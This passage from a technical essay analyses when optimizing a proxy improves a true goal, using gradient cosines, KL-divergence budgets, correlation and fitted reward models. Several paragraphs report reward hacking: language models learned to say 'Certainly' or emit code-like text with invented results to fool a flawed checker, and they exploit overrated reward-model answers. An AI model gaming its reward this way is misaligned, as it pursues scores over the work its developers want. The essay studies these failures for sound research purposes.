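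| Steps | Progress | Sideways distance, fresh errors | Overall cosine | Sideways distance, fixed error | Overall cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.71 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.995 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

Shorter steps also help when the error is new at each step. In the quadratic model, the optimizer then makes progress on average as long as each step is shorter than 2cz. If the error is fixed, the turning point depends on the total distance travelled, so shorter steps only delay it.

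*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration that training can succeed with poor gradients. It studied two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on tasks such as teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. The algorithms typically estimated each gradient from about 2,000 recorded actions, and the researchers compared these estimates with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million actions. The cosine between the two was low, sometimes zero or even negative, yet the agents kept improving. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) later found that on one task, moving a robot arm to a target, the agents that learned better had less accurate gradient estimates.

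Evolution strategies are a more extreme case. They make random changes to a model's weights, score each altered copy, and move the model by an average of the changes weighted by their scores. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained language models with seven billion weights this way, using only 30 altered copies per step. For much of training, every copy scored worse than the original, yet the averaged step improved the model.

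Fisher's model helps to explain this. The changes were so large that the curvature penalty outweighed the gain from almost all of them. But random changes in a very high-dimensional space all have nearly the same length, so their penalties are similar, and differences in score reflect which directions are better. Averaging preserves that information and shrinks the sideways part. Even so, Dailey and colleagues calculate that the model moves about 15,000 units sideways for each unit of progress, a cosine of roughly 0.00007.

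Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured how the sideways movement accumulates. They used evolution strategies to train a model with about four billion weights on four tasks in turn, for 100 steps each. The model's distance from its starting weights was 87 after the first task, then 123, 150 and 173. This is almost exactly proportional to the square root of the number of steps, as expected if the errors are independent. GRPO, a standard method that follows an estimated gradient, moved the model only 1.0 to 1.8 units. The two methods' overall changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Yet on the first task, an arithmetic puzzle, evolution strategies raised accuracy from 20.5 to 75.1 percent, and GRPO raised it to 74.5 percent.

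This is good evidence that a tiny cosine doesn't have to prevent learning. The run was far too short for the sideways errors to average out, so the model must have learned despite them, probably because its performance changes very little in most directions.

After all four tasks, the model trained with evolution strategies had dropped from 77.5 to 73.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had risen to 78.3. But on a test of following instructions, the evolution strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a progressive loss of earlier skills, which it attributes to weight changes about 1,000 times larger than GRPO's. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that large changes do not necessarily cause forgetting. There is therefore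 still dispute over how much sideways movement harms abilities that the reward leaves out.

In these experiments, the sideways movement came mostly from random sampling, whose errors average out over many steps, but a proxy's own mistakes do not. Suppose the proxy's gradient is the goal's gradient plus a constant error that is initially perpendicular to it. In the quadratic model, the optimizer stops where the error and the goal's gradient cancel, at a distance from the optimum equal to the length of the error. If the initial cosine is 0.1, the error is about ten times as long as the goal's initial gradient, so an optimizer that starts 10 units from the optimum ends about 100 units away. If the error had the same length but a new random direction at each step, the optimizer would end up close to the optimum, provided its steps were short enough.

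*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion more generally. Training with a consistent error in the gradient usually gets only near the best solution, and how near depends on the error. The exception is an error that is never larger than the gradient itself, because it has to shrink as the optimizer approaches the solution.

Both kinds of error appear in the study by Ilyas and colleagues. PPO and TRPO take steps to increase a substitute function meant to approximate the reward. Late in training, steps that raised the substitute often lowered the true reward. With far more data per step, TRPO's steps matched the true reward much better, so its problem was largely noise. PPO's steps still led to lower reward, which suggests that the substitute function itself was the problem.

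Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained language models on sums of decimal numbers, using an automatic checker to reward correct answers, and introduced mistakes into the checker. When it flipped rewards at random, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains why. If the checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of bad answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of good ones, independently of what the answers contain, the training signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If this factor is positive, the signal still favours correct answers.

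Systematic mistakes had more varied effects. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid it, and this only slowed training. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to say it and stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", they began to write code-like text with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that this kind of collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at first, so the initial error rate does not reliably predict the outcome.

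A reward model with frozen weights makes the same error every time it scores the same answer. The direction of its error can change as the language model's answers change, but the language model can also learn to produce more of the answers that score too high. It couldn't learn to do this if the errors were random noise.

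## Does the angle depend on how steps are measured?

The cosines so far are based on a step length equal to the square root of the sum of the step's squared coordinates. In the school example, this rule makes an hour of laboratory work count as much as an hour of past papers. Mathematicians call such a rule a metric. It determines the length of a step in each direction and which directions are perpendicular, so other metrics can give different angles.

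### Rescaling one coordinate

Suppose a school can vary the hours of explanation and the number of mock exams per term. One more hour of explanation raises both test scores and understanding by 1 point. One more mock exam raises scores by 1 point but lowers understanding by 1, because it displaces lessons. The gradient of test scores, the proxy, is then (1, 1), the gradient of understanding, the goal, is (1, −1), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.

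If the school counts explanation in blocks of ten hours instead, one more block adds 10 points to both the proxy and the goal. The lists become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is about 0.98. If it counts in units of six minutes, the lists are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and the cosine is about −0.98.

| Unit of explanation | Cosine | Steepest step of length one for the proxy | Change in understanding |
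|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0 | 0.71 hours, 0.71 exams | 0 |
| Ten hours | 0.98 | 9.95 hours, 0.10 exams | +9.85 |
| Six minutes | −0.98 | 0.01 hours, 1.00 exams | −0.99 |

The school is the same in all three rows, but an optimizer that takes the steepest step does very different things depending on the units.

In any number of dimensions, the choice of metric can make two gradients perpendicular, almost parallel or almost opposite, provided they don't lie along one line. Let p and g be their lists of rates. One metric treats p and g as perpendicular axes. Another treats p and the difference g − p as perpendicular axes, with lengths 1 and 0.1, so the cosine between p and g is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. Using the sum g + p in place of the difference gives about −0.995. A statement such as "the cosine is 0.01" is therefore incomplete without the metric.

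Once the optimizer has taken a particular step δ, though, the units no longer matter, because the first-order change in the goal, ∇G · δ, comes to the same number in any units. The metric matters because it determines which step is steepest. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives the general rule. If the squared length of a step δ is δᵀAδ for some matrix A, the steepest direction for the proxy is A⁻¹p. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number.) The cosine between the proxy's steepest direction and the goal's is then

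gᵀA⁻¹p / √(gᵀA⁻¹g · pᵀA⁻¹p),

which is the ordinary cosine if A treats all coordinates alike.

A neural network's internal coordinates can be stretched without changing what the network does. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied a layer's internal vectors by a matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse, so that the two changes cancelled. A network that reads handwritten digits made exactly the same predictions, but the cosine between pairs of its internal vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In a network that classifies photographs, the average change was 0.05. The same algebra applies to gradients, although these measurements were of internal vectors.

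*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) concludes that this freedom can make the cosines between learned vectors arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training that leaves the angles undetermined, and disappears if training forces every vector to have length one. By the same reasoning, a cosine between two gradients is meaningful if the optimization process fixes the metric.

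### What movement costs the optimizer

When an optimizer has limited resources, the relevant metric is the one that measures the resources each step uses, because the optimizer's best step is the one that raises the proxy most for a given amount of resources.

In the pay model of the previous section, effort was equally costly on every task, and a measure secured a share of the best surplus equal to the squared cosine. Budde generalizes the cost of effort to aᵀKa, where the matrix K records how costly each task is and how the tasks interact. An agent who earns *s* per point of the measure now chooses a = (s/2)K⁻¹p, and the measure's share of the best surplus becomes

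(gᵀK⁻¹p)² / (gᵀK⁻¹g · pᵀK⁻¹p).

This is the square of the general cosine, with K as the metric.

In the four-activity school, the ordinary cosine was 0.2 and the share 4 percent. If an hour of drilling pupils on past papers or exam technique takes a teacher 16 times as much effort as an hour of anything else, the cosine rises to 0.49 and the share to 24 percent. If drilling takes only a quarter as much effort, the cosine falls to 0.10 and the share to 1 percent. A school can therefore improve its proxy by making drilling harder, without changing the test.

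Tasks can also interact. In Budde's example there are two tasks, and only the first has value to the principal, so g = (1, 0). The measure rewards both equally, so p = (1, 1). If the tasks don't interact and effort costs a₁² + a₂², the best surplus is 1/4 and the measure yields 1/8, a share of 1/2. Budde then makes the tasks complements, so that work on one lowers the cost of further work on the other. The cost becomes

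a₁² + a₂² − a₁a₂.

Now even a principal who values only the first task wants some work on the second, because it makes the first easier. The best effort is (2/3, 1/3), which yields a surplus of 1/3. The measure still leads the agent to work equally on both tasks, but equal work is closer to the best effort than before. It yields a surplus of 1/4, which is 3/4 of the best possible surplus, up from 1/2.

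Budde describes 3/4 as the squared cosine of the angle between the best effort and the effort that the measure induces. This is correct only if the angle is also measured with K as the metric. The ordinary squared cosine between (2, 1) and (1, 1) is 0.9, which overstates what the principal gets.

Budde also shows that redefining the tasks restores the ordinary cosine. One new task is proportional to the sum of the old efforts and the other to their difference. After suitable rescaling, the new tasks are equally costly and don't interact, and the ordinary squared cosine is again 3/4. But the second new task involves a negative amount of one of the old ones, so nobody could describe it as a job. Choosing a metric and choosing coordinates amount to the same decision, and the natural coordinates for describing the work may not be the ones in which the angle matters.

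### A budget of KL divergence

Developers who train a chatbot against a reward model often limit how far its behaviour can drift from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. If the original model gives an action probability π₀(a) and the optimized model gives it π(a), the KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over actions drawn from the optimized model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that draws only from the top 1 percent of the original model's answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the original.

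The effect of such a budget has an exact solution in a simple case. Suppose actions are vectors drawn from a Gaussian base distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and that the proxy and the goal are linear, P = p · a and G = g · a. On the base distribution, their standard deviations and their correlation are

σ_P = √(pᵀΣp), σ_G = √(gᵀΣg), ρ = gᵀΣp / (σ_P σ_G).

The distribution that raises the average proxy most for a given KL divergence is an exponential tilt, as Lam (2013) explains in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*. A tilt multiplies the probability of each action by a factor proportional to e^(λP(a)), so high-scoring actions become more likely, and a larger λ makes the shift stronger. Tilting a Gaussian slides it along without changing its shape. Its mean moves from zero to λΣp, and the KL divergence of this move is

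KL = ½ (λΣp)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (λΣp) = ½ λ² σ_P².

Spending the whole budget therefore requires λ = √(2KL)/σ_P, which matches the solution for this case in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). At the new mean, the goal averages g · (λΣp), which equals λρσ_Pσ_G. Substituting λ gives

change in G = ρ σ_G √(2KL).

Tilting towards the goal itself would gain σ_G√(2KL), so optimizing the proxy achieves a fraction of the best available improvement equal to the correlation ρ. The formula has the same form as the first-order rule, with √(2KL) as the step length, σ_G as the goal's steepness and ρ in place of the cosine. The correlation is itself a cosine under the metric in which the squared length of a step δ is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Steps are long under this metric in directions where the base distribution hardly varies.

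The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula. Suppose an action has a million independent coordinates, 100 with a standard deviation of 1 and 999,900 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The goal is the sum of the first 100 coordinates, and the proxy is the sum of all of them. The ordinary cosine is 0.01, but the correlation is 0.995. With a budget of 8 nats, optimizing the proxy raises the goal by 39.8, out of a possible 40. A shift of the same ordinary length along the proxy's ordinary gradient would raise the goal by only 0.4 and would require about 8 million nats, because nearly all of it would be in directions where the base distribution hardly varies.

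The correlation can also be far below the cosine. Suppose a chatbot's answers vary in accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point and, independently, in length with a standard deviation of 100 words. The goal is accuracy, and the proxy is accuracy plus 0.1 points per word. The lists of rates are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), so the cosine is 0.995. But most of the variation in the proxy comes from length, so the correlation is only 0.10. Optimizing the proxy with a budget of 2 nats raises average accuracy by 0.2 points and average length by 199 words. If length were counted in hundreds of words, the cosine would also be 0.10.

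OpenAI reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically move a model by around 10 nats of KL divergence before the true objective began to fall. Moving it that far by sampling many answers to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one would take about 60,000 answers per question. At 10 nats, √(2KL) is about 4.5. In any number of dimensions, a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 would then raise the goal by about 2.2 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.01 would raise it by less than 0.05.

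High dimension can still matter indirectly, by making ρ small. If p and g are independent random directions, their correlation is typically about one over the square root of the base distribution's effective dimension. But under a KL budget, premise 2, that the proxy's gradient is randomly placed, becomes the claim that the proxy and the goal are nearly uncorrelated on the base distribution. If people can judge the goal on individual answers, developers can check this claim on a sample of the original model's answers. It is false for any reward model that is reasonably good at telling that model's better answers from its worse ones.

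### Pixels, motor commands and text

Ordinary distance has some physical basis for images and robots. A small change in every pixel's brightness makes a small change to the picture. The heat an electric motor loses grows roughly with the square of its torque, so for a robot with identical motors, the sum of squared torques is a reasonable measure of an action's size. If the hip and the finger have different motors, the designer has to decide how to weight each one.

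A chatbot's action is a string of words, and text can't change gradually from "yes" to "no". Neither the proxy nor the goal therefore has a gradient with respect to the text itself, so we can only measure the angle between their gradients in some other, continuous coordinates.

Steps can be measured by how much they change the model's weights. But Cain's cancelling changes show that different weights can produce identical behaviour, and the steepest direction in weight space depends on which version the developers use. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) describes an alternative, which measures the length of small steps by KL divergence and takes the steepest direction under that measure. The resulting change in the model's behaviour does not depend on how its designers laid out the weights.

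Another option is to use a language model's internal vectors for text. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared the vectors for 128 randomly chosen entities from Wikidata, an open database. The angles between them were consistently off 90 degrees under the ordinary metric, because the vectors shared a dominant direction, but centred close to 90 degrees under a different metric. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) likewise adjusts for covariance before measuring angles, because correlations in the data can distort them. Whether unrelated concepts in a language model look perpendicular may therefore depend on the metric.

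Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that the distance between two internal vectors should be measured by how much the model's next-word probabilities differ, again using KL divergence. They apply this to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its internal vectors. The usual method trains a probe, a list of numbers that detects a concept, and adds it to the vector. Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch. A probe, like a gradient, lists sensitivities to each coordinate. Turning sensitivities into a step requires a metric, and adding the probe directly assumes the ordinary one.

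The choice of metric had visible effects when Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, from plain verbs towards their third-person forms. In a sentence where the next word could be "maintain", the usual method gave a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. Their method, which fits the step to KL divergence, moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains". Both methods used the same probe, so the usual method's side effects came partly from its metric.

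KL divergence provides a local metric even though words are discrete, because word probabilities vary smoothly. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that adding two nearby vectors u and v separately to a model's internal state produces two sets of word probabilities whose KL divergence is about ½(u − v)ᵀF(u − v), where the matrix F depends on the model and its current probabilities.

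The correlation formula needs even less geometry, since an exponential tilt can be defined for any set of actions with probabilities. Lam proves that, for a small budget, the highest average a function h can reach is its original average plus √(2 Var(h) KL), plus smaller terms. The result requires only that h varies and that its extreme values are rare enough. A slight tilt towards P raises the average of G at a rate equal to the covariance of P and G, so for small budgets G again changes by about ρσ_G√(2KL), whether the actions are vectors or sentences.

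This considerably weakens the geometric argument for text. If the optimizer has a KL budget, the first-order gain depends on how well the proxy's scores track the goal across answers the model already gives, not on the number of weights. If nothing limits KL divergence and the optimizer follows the gradient in weight space, the ordinary cosine between the weight gradients still determines the first-order gain.

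### Conditions on the correlation formula

The exact formula assumes linear functions. With a fixed positive correlation, the goal would keep rising, but in practice it can peak and then fall because the correlation can weaken or reverse far from the base distribution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL. It also found that the true score rose this way at first and then declined, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

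The correlation also depends on how much data the developers have. Aouad and colleagues model answers as having independent Gaussian rewards, with no geometry at all, and prove that the goal's gain is at most

σ_G √(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where M is the number of human comparisons and q is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons and q equal to one in a thousand, the logarithm is 6.4. Any budget beyond 6.4 nats then adds nothing to the ceiling, which is 3.6 standard deviations. In tests with language models, a large reward model stood in for the human judges, and a curve of this general shape fitted the results closely.

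The assumption of a Gaussian base matters more as the budget grows. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), no algorithm can raise a reward by more than σ√(2KL) if the reward's extreme values are as rare as a Gaussian's, but somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to KL to this bound. For example, if scores follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, the Gaussian formula gives a proxy gain of 0.20 at 0.02 nats, close to the true maximum of 0.21. At 10 nats it gives 4.5, but the true maximum is 12.6.

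With still heavier tails, the budget may not protect the goal at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score at almost no KL divergence, while the goal value stays the same, by producing a few greatly overrated answers slightly more often. The reward models they tested did not seem to have this flaw. They searched one model for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1 percent of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points.

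Many developers enforce the budget by subtracting β times the KL divergence from the score instead of setting a fixed limit. In the Gaussian case, the optimizer then reaches a KL divergence of σ_P²/(2β²) nats, so halving β quadruples the divergence. Even a strict limit constrains rare behaviour only weakly, because a model can go from doing something once in a million answers to once in a hundred with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats.

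A high correlation does not protect the goal if the optimizer exceeds its budget. Suppose that in the million-coordinate example the goal is the sum of the first 100 coordinates minus the sum of the other 999,900, while the proxy is still the sum of all of them. The correlation is 0.98, and an optimizer with a budget of 8 nats raises the goal by 39.4. But the ordinary cosine is −0.9998, so an optimizer that ignores the budget and follows the proxy's ordinary gradient lowers the goal almost as fast as possible.

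## Can a proxy correlate with the goal and still point elsewhere?

It can, because correlation weights each direction by how much the data vary in it, while the ordinary cosine weights all directions equally. If the proxy and the goal are linear, P = p · a and G = g · a, and the actions have covariance matrix Σ, then

correlation = pᵀΣg / (√(pᵀΣp) √(gᵀΣg)),

cosine = pᵀg / (√(pᵀp) √(gᵀg)).

The correlation and the cosine agree for every pair of functions only if the data vary equally in all directions. In that case Σ is a single number times the identity matrix, and the number cancels. If the data hardly vary in some direction, the proxy can be badly wrong about that direction with almost no effect on the correlation, but the error still has its full effect on the cosine.

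### A correlation of 0.9995 and a cosine of 0.032

Suppose actions have 10,000 independent coordinates. Ten of them have variance 1, and the other 9,990 have variance 0.000001 (a standard deviation of 0.001). The goal is the sum of the ten high-variance coordinates, so g has weight 1 on each of them and 0 elsewhere. The proxy also has weight 1 on those ten, but has weight +1 or −1 on each of the others.

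For the correlation, pᵀΣg is 10 and gᵀΣg is 10. The proxy's own variance is slightly larger:

pᵀΣp = 10 + 9,990 × 0.000001 = 10.00999.

The correlation is therefore 10/√(10 × 10.00999), or 0.9995. The dot product pᵀg is also 10, but the vectors have lengths √10 and √10,000, so their cosine is 10/(3.162 × 100), or 0.032. The angle between them is about 88 degrees.

This proxy is excellent by any ordinary test. If the coordinates are Gaussian, it ranks two random actions in the right order about 99 times in 100. Among actions drawn from the data, an action that scores one point higher on the proxy is on average almost exactly one point better on the goal.

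A step of length one along the proxy's gradient changes every coordinate by 0.01. This raises the proxy by 100 points and the goal by 0.1, although a developer extrapolating from the data would expect the goal to rise by about 100 points too. The best step of the same length would have raised the goal by 3.2. A change of 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation for each of the ten important coordinates and ten standard deviations for each of the others.

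By the formula in the previous section, an optimizer with a KL budget would achieve 99.95 percent of the best available gain. The cosine of 0.032 matters for an optimizer that measures its steps by ordinary length instead.

The size of the unwanted weights affects the two measures very differently:

| Size of the proxy's weight on each low-variance coordinate | Correlation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
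| 0.01 | above 0.9999999 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.999995 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.0032 |

As the weights grow from 0.01 to 1, the cosine between the proxy and goal gradients drops sharply, but the correlation between the proxy and the goal falls by only 0.0005. If people supplied the goal values, their ordinary disagreements would hide a change that small.

### What a fit recovers where the data vary

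Nobody would choose such weights by hand, but fitting a proxy to data might produce them. The simplest case is a linear fit to data that vary equally in all *d* directions. Suppose there are *n* examples, fewer than *d*, each with its exact goal value.

Many weight vectors match all the examples. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent starting from zero converges to the shortest of them, called the minimum-norm fit. Each training step adds multiples of the example vectors to the weights, so p stays in the span of those vectors, which is the set of all sums of their multiples.

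At the end of training, p · x = g · x for every example x. The difference g − p is therefore perpendicular to every example, and p is the shadow that g casts on their span. Since g is p plus something perpendicular to p, the product g · p equals ‖p‖², and

cosine = ‖p‖² / (‖g‖ ‖p‖) = ‖p‖ / ‖g‖.

The span of *n* random examples is a random subspace with *n* dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the span lies along the first *n* axes, the squared length of the shadow is the sum of the first *n* squared coordinates of g. Each of these averages ‖g‖²/d, because g now points in a random direction relative to the axes. So

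cos² ≈ n/d,

compared with 1/d for a random direction.

In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between the proxy's gradient and the goal's is about 0.1 with 100 examples, 0.32 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 5,000, while a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.01 in size. With a single example, the cosine is no larger than a random direction's, but it is always positive because the label shows which way along the example the goal increases. Premise 2, that the proxy's gradient is no more likely to point towards the goal's than in any other direction, is therefore false even with one example.

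A low cosine is also easy to detect in this case. The data vary equally in all directions, so the proxy's correlation with the goal on new examples equals the cosine. A proxy with a cosine of 0.32 therefore makes visibly poor predictions.

Real labels contain noise. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the goal across the data divided by the variance of the errors in the labels. Hastie and colleagues derive the typical length and error of the fit when *n* and *d* are both large. For n greater than d, their results imply

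cos² ≈ 1 / (1 + d / ((n − d)S)),

and for n less than d,

cos² ≈ (n/d) / (1 + d / ((d − n)S)).

With 10,000 dimensions and noise as large as the signal, so that S = 1, the cosines are:

| Examples | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 9,900 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 11,000 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 110,000 | 1 | 0.95 |

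The noisy column falls before it rises again. When *n* is close to *d*, the fit has barely enough parameters to match every label, errors included, and matching them requires very large weights. A penalty on the size of the weights removes the dip. With the best penalty, 10,000 noisy examples in 10,000 dimensions give a cosine of about 0.62.

If the data vary enough in every direction, the gradient of a proxy fitted to them approaches the goal's gradient as the number of examples grows. Testing the proxy on new data shows how close the two gradients are.

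### Noisy labels and low-variance directions

The data in the opening example vary almost entirely along ten directions, which makes learning easier if the labels are exact. Starting from zero and fitting 1,000 exact labels gives a cosine above 0.999, although n/d is only 0.1, because the ten important coordinates dominate every example. When the goal depends on the high-variance directions, the quality of the fit depends on the number of examples relative to the effective dimension.

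Noise in the labels reverses this. Suppose each of the 1,000 labels has an error with a standard deviation of 1, compared with 3.2 for the goal. Ten coordinates can't match 1,000 separate errors, so a fit that matches every label has to use the other 9,990. These vary so little that the fit needs large weights on them, about 3.3 on average. On new data the effects of these weights nearly cancel, so the correlation with the goal is still about 0.99, but the cosine is only about 0.01, the same size as a random direction's.

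Collecting more data helps slowly. When examples greatly outnumber coordinates, the typical error in a least-squares weight is

(noise in the labels) / (standard deviation of the coordinate × √n).

With a million examples and the same noise, the error is 0.001 for the ten high-variance coordinates and 1 for each of the others. This is essentially the proxy from the start of the section, with a correlation of 0.9995 and a cosine of 0.032, so an ordinary fit can produce it without any bias in the labels. Raising the cosine to 0.95 would take ten billion examples.

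*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) proves a similar scaling for networks with several linear layers. If the data have a small standard deviation σ in the directions that don't affect the goal, keeping the fitted slopes in those directions from becoming large requires a number of examples proportional to 1/σ². In the paper's experiments, networks with nonlinear neurons needed many more examples.

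Reward models have the same weakness. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows that, for linear rewards, the comparison-based fit from the first section converges to the true weights when the error is measured as (p − g)ᵀΣ(p − g), which weights the error in each direction by the data's variance in that direction. In the opening example, this error is about 0.01, while the ordinary squared distance between the two weight vectors is 9,990.

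For comparisons, Σ describes differences between answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) builds Σ by subtracting the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's features in each pair. A feature can therefore vary widely across the data set without being covered by the comparisons. For example, if both answers in every pair are in the same language, the comparisons carry no information about how much the choice of language matters.

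Training also corrects errors slowly along low-variance directions. In a linear fit with step size η, each step multiplies the error along a direction of variance *s* by 1 − ηs. With a step size of 0.5, the error on the ten high-variance coordinates halves at every step and falls to about a millionth of its starting value after 20 steps. On the low-variance coordinates, 95 percent of the initial error remains after 100,000 steps. If the weights started at random values, the proxy's gradient on those coordinates is still almost entirely random, even though training seems to have finished long before.

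*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) proves, for logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, that classifiers learn slowly in directions where the data vary little. For example, suppose a classifier has to separate birds from insects. Wing length varies a great deal and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak would distinguish the rest, but it varies less, so the classifier learns to use it more slowly.

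In this example the goal depends on the low-variance feature, so a fit that stops early gives it too little weight. Haldar and colleagues found that much longer training, or methods that adjust for the different curvatures, made classifiers far more robust to small input changes. This suggests that the information was in the data but ordinary training had not yet used it.

### Directions that the data never enter

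If the data don't vary at all in some directions, extra examples and training don't help there. He and colleagues show this for plain linear regression. Every example has a zero in the corresponding coordinates, so the weights on those coordinates never affect the training error, and gradient descent never changes them. The fitted function's slope in each of those directions therefore stays at its weight's initial value.

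Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this to a simple neural network. The network has *m* neurons and computes

N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁ · x) + … + u_m max(0, w_m · x).

A neuron is active if wᵢ · x is positive, and otherwise contributes nothing. Each coordinate of each wᵢ starts as an independent Gaussian number with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each output weight uᵢ is set randomly to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. The training examples lie on a subspace of dimension d − ℓ, so they leave ℓ directions uncovered. Gradient descent trains the wᵢ to sort the examples into two classes.

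Take any point x₀ on the subspace, and let *k* be the number of neurons active there after training. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to the subspace has length at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

In 10,000 dimensions with 9,990 uncovered directions and half the neurons active, this is 0.5.

To prove this, Melamed and colleagues first rotate the space so that the data occupy the first d − ℓ coordinates. Every example then has zeros in the last ℓ coordinates, so training leaves those coordinates of each wᵢ at their random starting values. The gradient there is the sum of these untrained parts over the active neurons, each multiplied by its uᵢ. Which neurons are active after training depends only on the first d − ℓ coordinates, which are independent of the rest. The sum is therefore a Gaussian vector with variance k/(md)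 in each of ℓ coordinates, and its squared length is close to kℓ/(md). The theorem's bound allows for a squared length half as large.

This Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction within the uncovered subspace. The random placement in premise 2 follows here from the random starting weights rather than from a principle of indifference. The cosine between this part of the proxy's gradient and any fixed uncovered direction is typically about 1/√ℓ.

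The random part can also be much longer than the learned part. If examples of different classes are about 100 units apart and the network's output changes by 10 between them, its average slope along that path is 0.1. The random part typically has a length of about 0.7 in this case. Even if the learned part points exactly along the goal's gradient, the whole gradient's cosine with the goal's gradient is only 0.14.

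Melamed and colleagues also prove that moving along one fixed uncovered direction can change the network's classification of points anywhere on the subspace, though the distance required differs from point to point. An optimizer that moves in this direction repeats the same error at each step, so the errors add up. But this second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), so with 9,990 uncovered directions it covers networks of only about 20 neurons. They call this requirement a limitation of their proof, and the theorem about gradients doesn't have this requirement.

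The gradient theorem holds for any number and arrangement of examples within the subspace, but its assumptions about training are more restrictive. Training the output weights too would change the size of the leftover gradient but not the leftover first-layer weights. Adam, a common training method that rescales each coordinate separately, can change those leftover weights because its steps can leave the span of the examples.

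The reward model's starting weights also matter. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a very large body of text. Weights that human comparisons leave unchanged keep their nonrandom values from that earlier training.

### Smaller starting weights and weight penalties

The leftover gradient shrinks in proportion to the starting weights. Melamed and colleagues show that if those weights have standard deviation β, the leftover gradient's length is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same probability as before. In 10,000 dimensions, reducing β from the standard 0.01 to about 0.00007 limits this length to 0.01, compared with at least 0.5 in the example above.

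He and colleagues prove that deep linear networks whose weights start very close to zero take a long time to move away from it.

Penalizing the squared size of the weights has a similar effect to starting with smaller weights. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, and nothing in the data counteracts this shrinkage. If ηλ is 0.0001, it takes about 50,000 steps to reduce them to 1/141 of their starting size, which again limits the leftover gradient to 0.01. A run of 1,000 steps shrinks them by only about 10 percent.

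Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in the network's first layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after reducing the images to a 32-dimensional subspace of the original 784 dimensions. Changes perpendicular to that subspace then had to be larger to alter the network's classifications, while changes within it worked about as well as before.

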